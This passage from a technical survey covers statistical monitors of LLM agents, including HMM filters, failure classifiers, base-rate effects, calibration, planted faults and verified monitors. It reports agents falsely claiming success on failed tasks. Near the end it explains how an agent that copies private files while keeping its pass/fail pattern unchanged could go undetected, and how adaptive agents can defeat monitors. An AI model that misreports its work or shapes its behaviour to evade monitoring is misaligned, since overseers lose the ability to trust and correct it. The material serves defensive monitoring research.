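Activities before the most recent one also help predict what an agent will do next. On SWE-agent, a dataset of 2,000 runs by coding agents, the uncertainty about the next activity is 1.07 bits given only the last activity, but 0.69 bits for a model that uses the last seven. A hidden state is one way to carry that history forward. Cho and colleagues fitted HMMs with the Baum–Welch algorithm, using as many states as each automaton had, but compared the HMMs and automata only on the share of steps in new runs that each could accept. That share was close to 100 percent for both, and they chose the automaton because its states have readable names. The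 share also fails to separate successful runs from failed ones, so the comparison doesn't show which model would make the better alarm.

### Predicting which runs fail

For each run, Cho and colleagues compute the average surprise per activity, the largest surprise, the change in surprise between the two halves of the run, and two similar measures. They add information about each state, including how often the agent visits it, how long the messages in that state are, and how often those messages report an error. A classifier trained on labelled runs then uses these measures together to predict failure.

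The AUROC measures the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. On held-out runs, the AUROC was 0.941 for customer service in telecoms, 0.903 for web browsing and 0.799 for SWE-agent. The lowest value on real runs was 0.774, for agents operating a desktop computer.

Surprise by itself does much worse. On SWE-agent, the average surprise under a Markov chain had an AUROC of 0.452, slightly worse than guessing. The likelihood ratio between a chain fitted to failed runs and one fitted to successful runs reached 0.626. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test that uses the same activities could beat this ratio if both chains were right. But a simple classifier using only features of the activities, such as their frequencies and the length of the run, reached 0.793, so at least one of the chains must describe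 the runs badly.

The same kind of classifier reached 0.813 with the automaton's per-state features. The extra 0.02 may not come from the automaton, because those features also include message lengths and error rates, which the other classifier did not have.

These scores also use the whole run. One of the strongest signs of success on SWE-agent is that the agent reached the step of submitting its work, which a monitor can't know in advance. The AUROC was 0.66 with only the first quarter of each run and 0.73 with the first half. Even these figures are hard to use directly, since an operator doesn't know during a run when a quarter or half of it has passed.

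Cho and colleagues also report that their method had a higher average AUROC than ProbGuard across five datasets (0.817 against 0.641), but they ran ProbGuard without the hand-written safety statements it depends on.

Results from changing the language model are more encouraging. In three customer service datasets, four different models performed the same tasks. Classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.877 when trained and tested on runs of the same model, and 0.786 when the test runs came from a different model. The worst pair scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, so a detector may keep most of its accuracy or lose almost all of it when an operator replaces the language model.

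### A live monitor compared with flagging everything

The study also simulates a monitor that could stop a run early. The monitor uses no classifier and raises an alarm when the agent's cycle rate, a measure of how much it repeats itself, exceeds a threshold and the agent has visited a minimum number of different states. It can also raise an alarm when the agent stays in the same state for five steps.

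On SWE-agent, 95.5 percent of the failed runs triggered an alarm (the recall), and 85.9 percent of the alarms were for runs that failed (the precision). On average, the alarm came 32 percent of the way through the run. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and comes to 0.904 here. This looks excellent until one considers the base rate, the share of runs that fail anyway. On SWE-agent it was 84.3 percent. A rule that flags every run has a precision of 0.843 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.914, higher than the monitor's.

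Out of 1,000 such runs, 843 fail and 157 succeed. The monitor flags about 937, of which 805 fail and 132 succeed. Those 132 false alarms are 84 percent of the successful runs, so an operator who stopped every flagged run would lose most of the agent's useful work.

The table below shows the same calculation for all four datasets in the simulation. The base rates and the last two columns are derived from the published precision, recall and improvement over the base rate.

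| Dataset | Runs that fail | Failed runs flagged | F1 | F1 if every run is flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 84% | 96% | 0.904 | 0.914 | 84% |
| Airline customer service | 60% | 79% | 0.776 | 0.75 | 37% |
| Retail customer service | 33% | 60% | 0.409 | 0.49 | 65% |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 16% | 100% | 0.276 | 0.28 | 100% |

Only the airline monitor provides much information. On the retail data, successful runs were more likely to trigger an alarm than failed ones, and on SWE-smith the monitor flagged every run.

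Cho and colleagues acknowledge the F1 problem on SWE-agent and give the score for flagging every run. They say their AUROC of 0.66 from the first quarter of each run beats that rule, but any rule that treats all runs alike has an AUROC of 0.5, which is easy to beat. The 0.66 is also for features computed from the automaton, not for the monitor's own alarms.

The cycle rate may mostly measure how long a run is. If it is the share of steps that return to a state already visited, an agent that uses seven states will exceed the monitor's threshold of 0.778 at step 32, whatever it is doing. The published averages fit this reading. Failed runs that got stuck editing had a cycle rate of 0.924 over 99 steps, and those that gave up early had a rate of 0.755 over 29 steps. Both imply seven or eight different states. A simple limit of about thirty steps might do nearly as well as the monitor.

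Higher thresholds give more useful alarms. Cho and colleagues tested four thresholds on SWE-agent, using only the cycle rate. The third column is again calculated from their precision and recall.

| Cycle rate above | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Average point of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 85% | 72% | 39% of the run |
| 0.842 | 65% | 37% | 47% |
| 0.917 | 39% | 10% | 63% |
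| 0.957 | 11% | 0% | 59% |

At the third threshold, the monitor detects two in five failures and interrupts one in ten successful runs. This threshold has the lowest F1 of the first three, but many operators would prefer it. The false alarm rate in the last row is zero, but the test set contained only about 63 successful runs, so the true rate could be nearly 5 percent.

### Alarms on web agents

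*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) avoids the problem with F1 by fixing the false alarm rate first. The team collected 2,183 runs on two benchmarks of website tasks, using agents built on five language models. Their simplest monitor counts events such as repeated actions, loops and errors, then uses logistic regression to turn the counts into a risk estimate after each step.

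When allowed to stop at most 10 percent of successful runs by mistake, this monitor caught 32 percent of failures on one benchmark and 31 percent on the other. When the limit was 20 percent, it caught 43 and 45 percent. An alarm counted only if it came after the agent's decisive mistake and before the run ended. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same runs they used to measure detection. A more elaborate version, which queries the agent ten times at each step for its next action and measures how much the answers differ, made little consistent difference to early detection.

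The study also shows why labels for whole runs are a poor guide to individual steps. A run that fails at step 20 may have been fine until step 12. Pan and colleagues therefore had a language model find the first serious mistake that the agent never corrected, and labelled only the steps from there onwards as failing. Finding that step is difficult, and Dubey cites earlier work on multi-agent systems that identified the step responsible for a failure with only 14.2 percent accuracy. When Pan and colleagues checked 150 runs, the language model's choice was within one step of the human choice 80 percent of the time.

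At a risk threshold of 0.5, monitors trained on these labels stopped about 28 percent of successful runs, compared with 87 to 93 percent for monitors trained on final outcomes. Part of that difference is another effect of base rates. Relabelling the early steps of failed runs as normal leaves fewer steps labelled as failing, so the monitor's risk estimates are lower throughout and exceed 0.5 less often. A fairer comparison would set each monitor's threshold so that both caught the same share of failures.

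These labels are close to what a two-state HMM ("on track" and "failing") needs, but Pan and colleagues did not fit one. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026; latest version 25 September) does not fit one either. It predicts failure with a recurrent neural network and uses an automaton to help explain the warnings. Huang, Hu and colleagues checked one automaton built from customer service runs against five rules and found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successful. A detector trained on the benchmark's outcomes would learn to treat those runs as normal.

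### Whether a failing agent recovers

An HMM helps most when bad states last long enough for evidence to build up, but the studies disagree on how long they last. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step never recovered after an agent's first error, which would make a breakdown permanent. In the fitted model of Claude's reasoning, the bad state lasts 16 tasks on average. Cho and colleagues report that SWE-agent runs leave states associated with failure within two steps in 95.7 percent of cases.

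The studies' results may differ because each defines a bad state differently. If a step counts as correct only when every step before it is correct, then no step after a mistake can be correct. An agent that leaves the "edit" state may have changed its activity without correcting anything. In a series of separate questions, a wrong answer needn't affect the next one.

The choice affects the alarm considerably. In the running example, a pass after the three failures lowers the belief in U to 0.694. If recovery were impossible and everything else stayed the same, the belief would still be 0.90. An operator should therefore estimate the recovery probability from runs in which people judged each step by the alarm's definition of "unreliable".

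## Checking the detector before relying on it

A filter can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still give misleading beliefs if the model's probabilities are wrong. The operator should therefore test the detector on runs that the modeler did not use to fit the model.

### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its beliefs match the observed frequencies. For example, about 80 percent of the steps with a belief of about 0.8 in U should be bad. To check this, the operator groups labelled steps by belief and counts the bad ones in each group.

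Suppose 300 steps have beliefs near 0.8, but only 180 of them (60 percent) are bad. If beliefs are too high in every group, the model probably overestimates how often breakdowns occur, perhaps because the modeler added extra failed runs to the data. Re-estimating the initial and transition probabilities from an ordinary sample of runs is the remedy. If high beliefs are too high and low beliefs too low, the filter is probably counting repeated evidence, such as failed retries, more than once. Merging each retry with the original attempt may fix this. If neither remedy works, the operator can replace each belief with the observed share of bad steps in its group, so that 0.8 becomes 0.6, and test the conversion on further runs.

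Three hundred steps from ten runs are much weaker evidence than 300 steps from a hundred runs, because neighboring steps often belong to the same bad spell. The sample should also include steps with low beliefs, because reviewers who look only at runs that set off an alarm will never find the failures the detector missed. A well-calibrated detector can still be useless. In a long log from the running example, a program that ignored every check and always reported a belief of 1/3 would be perfectly calibrated.

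The labels should not come from the agent's own account of its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a customer service benchmark. Agents claimed success in 3 percent of failed runs in one domain and in 45 to 48 percent in others. Language models were also poor judges of these claims. With the same amount of human review, simple text classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best language model judge. It is safer to check the outcome directly, such as whether a booking exists, and to have people judge the individual steps.

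### Predictive residuals

The fit of the model can be tested without labels, using the predictive residuals described earlier. To test their whole distribution, it helps to put them on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$u_t = P(Y_t < y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}) + v_t\, P(Y_t = y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})$$

Here a pass counts as 0, a failure counts as 1, and $v_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. At the second check in the running example, the model gave the failure a probability of 0.135, so the residual is a random number between 0.865 and 1. If the model is right, the residuals are independent and uniform, as *Are Information criteria good enough to choose the right the number of regimes in Hidden Markov Models?* (2023) explains.

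If the reference model predicts a failure rate of 10 percent but the agent fails 20 percent of its checks, 20 percent of the residuals will be above 0.9 instead of 10 percent. The modeler should then re-estimate the emission probabilities or, for continuous scores, try a different shape for the density.

According to *Uncovering ecological state dynamics with hidden Markov models* (2020), correlation between successive residuals may mean that the hidden states' durations follow a distribution that a Markov chain can't reproduce, or that observations depend on one another within a state. Hard tasks that come in groups can also cause this correlation. The remedy may be to model durations differently, let emission probabilities depend on the previous result, or include task type as an input.

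A formal test measures how far the residuals are from uniform. Because the modeler fitted the model to the same data, this distance will be too small. The modeler can allow for this by refitting the model to simulated data, as when testing for a second state, and comparing the distances. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the model is right. For event counts, according to the 2023 paper, the test seems to detect a missing state only when the states' averages are quite different, especially in small samples.

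Simulated runs also help check features that matter to the operator, such as the longest series of failures. If real logs regularly contain ten failures in a row and simulated ones rarely do, the model is missing something even if its residuals look acceptable.

Adding hidden states can conceal such problems. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) simulated data with two true states and used BIC to choose the number of states. When the data met all the fitted model's assumptions, BIC always chose two. It chose three in 95 of 100 data sets when observations depended on one another within a state, and in all 100 when the time spent in one state did not follow the distribution the model assumed. If nobody can interpret a state, the modeler may therefore need to change an assumption instead of keeping the state.

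### How long each state lasts

In an HMM, the time spent in a state always has a geometric distribution. In the running example, an unreliable agent recovers with probability 0.10 at each step, so the probability that an unreliable spell lasts $k$ steps is

$$P(k) = 0.10 \times 0.90^{k-1}$$

The average spell lasts ten steps, but the most common length is one step, with a probability of 0.10. A spell of exactly ten steps has a probability of 0.039. If real breakdowns usually take several steps to clear up, the model will assign too much probability to early recovery.

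Measuring spell lengths on the Viterbi path is a poor way to check this. With the example's parameters, one or two failures between reliable steps are always more likely to be bad luck than a short breakdown. The path therefore never contains an unreliable spell of one or two steps in the middle of a run, although 19 percent of unreliable spells in the model are that short. The operator should measure durations in labelled runs, or compare the real Viterbi paths with paths from simulated runs.

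A hidden semi-Markov model removes the restriction. As *Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series* (2026) describes it, the process enters a state, draws a duration from that state's distribution, stays for that long, and then moves to a different state. The distribution can be a standard one, such as a shifted Poisson, or have a separate probability for each duration. If every state's duration distribution is geometric, the model is an ordinary HMM.

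The extra freedom requires more computing and more data. A log of 1,000 checks from the running example contains only about 33 unreliable spells, too few to estimate a separate probability for each of the first ten lengths. *Flexible estimation of the state dwell-time distribution in hidden semi-Markov models* (2021) uses a model with a separate probability for each short spell length and a geometric tail for longer spells. An HMM with additional states can represent this model exactly, so the usual algorithms still work.

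A simpler version replaces U with three states in a row, each with a 0.6 probability of failure and a 0.3 probability per step of moving on. An unreliable spell still lasts ten steps on average, but now lasts at least three and most often seven. After a pass, three failures and another pass, the belief that the agent is unreliable is 0.84, compared with 0.69 in the original model, because a spell that began recently is unlikely to be over.

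### Planting faults

To measure detection delay, the operator has to know when the fault occurred. The operator can take tasks from held-out runs, introduce a fault such as a deleted file the agent needs or a replaced document at a random step, and let the agent continue. The delay is the number of steps from the fault to the alarm. The operator should report missed faults separately because the average delay leaves them out.

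If alarms come much later than in simulations from the model, the fault probably raises the failure rate less than the model assumes. The modeler can re-estimate the bad state from some of the runs with planted faults and test it on the others. If the fault hardly changes the log, the detector needs another observation, such as a direct check of the output. Even if the detector catches all 20 planted faults, its true detection rate could be as low as 86 percent because the sample is small.

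A detector may also learn to recognize how the researchers planted the fault. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors meant to catch agents following instructions that an attacker hid in a tool's output. A classifier trained on the full text of synthetic runs had an AUROC of 0.999 on new runs from the same collection, but only 0.520, close to chance, on recorded runs from another benchmark. One of its strongest clues was the text "2026", which appeared in 74 percent of harmless training runs but in fewer than 5 percent of attacked ones.

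To check that the detector responds to a planted fault and not to how it was planted, the operator can plant each fault in several ways and make harmless changes by the same methods. If the harmless changes also set off alarms, the detector is responding to the planting method.

### When the reference model is out of date

A new language model, prompt or tool can change the log even if the agent is working well. Abbasi and colleagues showed this by hiding tool names from their detectors, as if every tool were new, without changing the runs. The false alarm rate rose from 19 to 66 percent for one detector and from 4.5 to 74 percent for another.

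An HMM can have the same problem because of the small constant that the modeler adds to avoid zero probabilities. Suppose there are 200 possible symbols, and the modeler observes 670 steps in R and 330 in U, then adds one to each count. A tool that never appeared has a probability of 1/870 in R and 1/530 in U. Each call to it multiplies the odds of U by 1.64, and ten calls multiply them by about 140 if the agent's state doesn't change, only because the modeler observed fewer steps in U. The modeler can avoid this with an "unknown tool" symbol that has the same probability in both states. Abbasi and colleagues used a related remedy for the second detector, a neural network. They replaced a fifth of the tool names with an "unknown" marker during training, which kept the false alarm rate between 5 and 7 percent even when every name was hidden.

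After any change, the operator should repeat a fixed set of tasks and compare the alarm rate and residuals with those from before the change. If a detector with a false alarm rate of 5 percent flags 14 of 100 runs, chance is an unlikely explanation. People then have to judge the runs, because the alarm rate alone can't show whether the reference model is out of date or the agent has gotten worse. If the runs are acceptable, the modeler should refit the model and reset the threshold.

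Resetting the threshold so that the detector flags the same share of runs as before is not enough to make it reliable in a new domain. When Abbasi and colleagues reset the threshold using 200 unlabelled runs from a new domain, the neural network's detection rate fell to between 12 and 27 percent, assuming that 2 percent of runs were attacks.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose 1 percent of 1,000 runs are bad, and the detector catches 90 percent of bad runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 bad runs and about 50 of the 990 good ones, so only 15 percent of its alarms are real. In general, the share of real alarms, or precision, is

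$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of bad runs, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. The same detector looks much better on a test set with many bad runs.

| Bad runs in 1,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test sets. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2 percent of runs were attacks, only 7.6 percent of its alarms would be correct. That share would rise to 11.7 percent if all the harmless runs were ordinary and fall to 3.9 percent if they were all designed to look suspicious.

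*StepShield* (2026) reports a language-model judge that detected 95.4 percent of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of the others. Rogue runs made up 8.1 percent of the test set, so 60 percent of the judge's alarms were correct. If only 1 percent of runs were rogue, about 15 percent of its alarms would be correct.

In the example with ten bad runs in 1,000, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.9 percent for half the alarms to be real, without losing any detections. A second check on flagged runs can help if it uses different evidence, such as the finished work. If it reads the same log, it may repeat the first detector's mistakes.

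The operator needs this calculation for a CUSUM score or a likelihood ratio, but not for a calibrated belief, which already includes the base rate.

### Verifying a monitor against a known model

van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, replace the filter with a finite automaton, which needs very little computing while the system runs. They start from a fully known HMM and require the automaton to raise an alarm on every observation sequence whose probability of danger is above a threshold, and on no safe sequence, up to a fixed length.

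In the running example, a simple automaton could raise an alarm whenever the last three checks have failed. For runs of up to four checks, it raises the same alarms as a rule that triggers when the belief reaches 0.9. The two rules can differ at five checks. After fail, fail, fail, pass, fail, the belief is 0.908, but the automaton raises no alarm.

The method finds such errors automatically. A learning program chooses sequences, uses an HMM filter to check whether each is dangerous, and builds a candidate automaton from the results. A second program then searches all sequences up to the length limit for a missed or false alarm. If it finds one, the learner uses that sequence to correct the automaton, and the process repeats until no errors remain. To avoid listing every sequence, van der Maas and Junges turn the search into a decision problem in which a policy chooses the observations one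 at a time. They prove that checking an automaton is coNP-complete, so an error is easy to confirm once found, but no known fast method always finds one.

For comparison, they also learned automata by testing candidates on up to 100,000 random sequences instead of searching all of them. In 6 of 38 benchmarks, the resulting automaton missed alarms. The full search could verify automata for as many as $10^{22}$ sequences, but the time it took rose quickly with sequence length. For a three-state model of driving on icy roads, one check took less than a second for sequences of up to 10 observations and about 21 minutes for sequences of up to 25.

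The proof applies to the HMM, not to the agent. If the real failure probability in U is 0.3 instead of the HMM's 0.6, a verified automaton will reproduce that error exactly.

### Monitoring with ranges of probabilities

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) handles uncertain parameters with an interval HMM, which gives a range for each transition probability. The monitor reports the highest risk under any HMM within those ranges. If the true HMM is within them, the reported risk is never lower than that of an ideal monitor given the exact probabilities.

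Suppose the breakdown probability in the running example is between 0.02 and 0.10 at every step, including the first. After the results pass, fail, fail, fail, the belief in U is between 0.84 and 0.96. If the alarm threshold is 0.9, a cautious monitor uses the upper value and raises an alarm, even though the lower value is below the threshold.

The ranges start wide and narrow as data arrive. If a range starts at 0.01 to 0.99 with the weight of ten observations, and the agent then breaks down 5 times in 100 visits to R, the new limits are

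$$\frac{10 \times 0.01 + 5}{110} = 0.046 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{10 \times 0.99 + 5}{110} = 0.135$$

When new data conflict with a range, the method can give the earlier data less weight. It also looks for observation sequences whose highest and lowest risks are far apart and collects more data on similar situations. This helped in most of the tests, though sometimes only slightly.

Skurka and colleagues tested the monitors on simulations of an aircraft landing near ground vehicles, robots avoiding each other, and the game of snakes and ladders. In one robot simulation, the ordinary HMM monitor underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. Averaged over all alarm thresholds, the interval monitor missed 71 percent of dangerous cases, compared with 76 percent for the ordinary HMM, but had a false alarm rate of 21 percent,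 compared with 17 percent. These rates are high partly because the average includes thresholds that nobody would use.

The guarantee depends on having the right hidden states. When the researchers left out some variables in snakes and ladders, the interval monitor underestimated many risks. In an aircraft simulation with 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal one, and a larger simulation did not finish within 12 hours. The method also learns from simulations in which the state is visible. For a language-model agent, people would have to label the states first, and their errors could put the true probabilities outside the ranges.

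### Changes that no monitor can detect

An alarm depends only on the observations and any random numbers the detector generates. If a change leaves the joint distribution of all the observations the same, the probability of an alarm also stays the same, so the detection rate equals the false alarm rate. Singh (2026) points out in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that this applies even to an evaluator that chooses its tests based on earlier results. For example, if an agent starts copying private files but its passes and failures follow the same pattern as before, no HMM fitted to those results can detect the change, however many runs the operator collects, although a record of file transfers might reveal it.

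A change is undetectable in this way only if the whole distribution stays the same. If the failure rate stays at 27 percent but failures start to come in longer streaks, a monitor can still detect the change. When an agent can adapt its behavior to the monitor, good results on earlier runs do not guarantee that the monitor will keep working.
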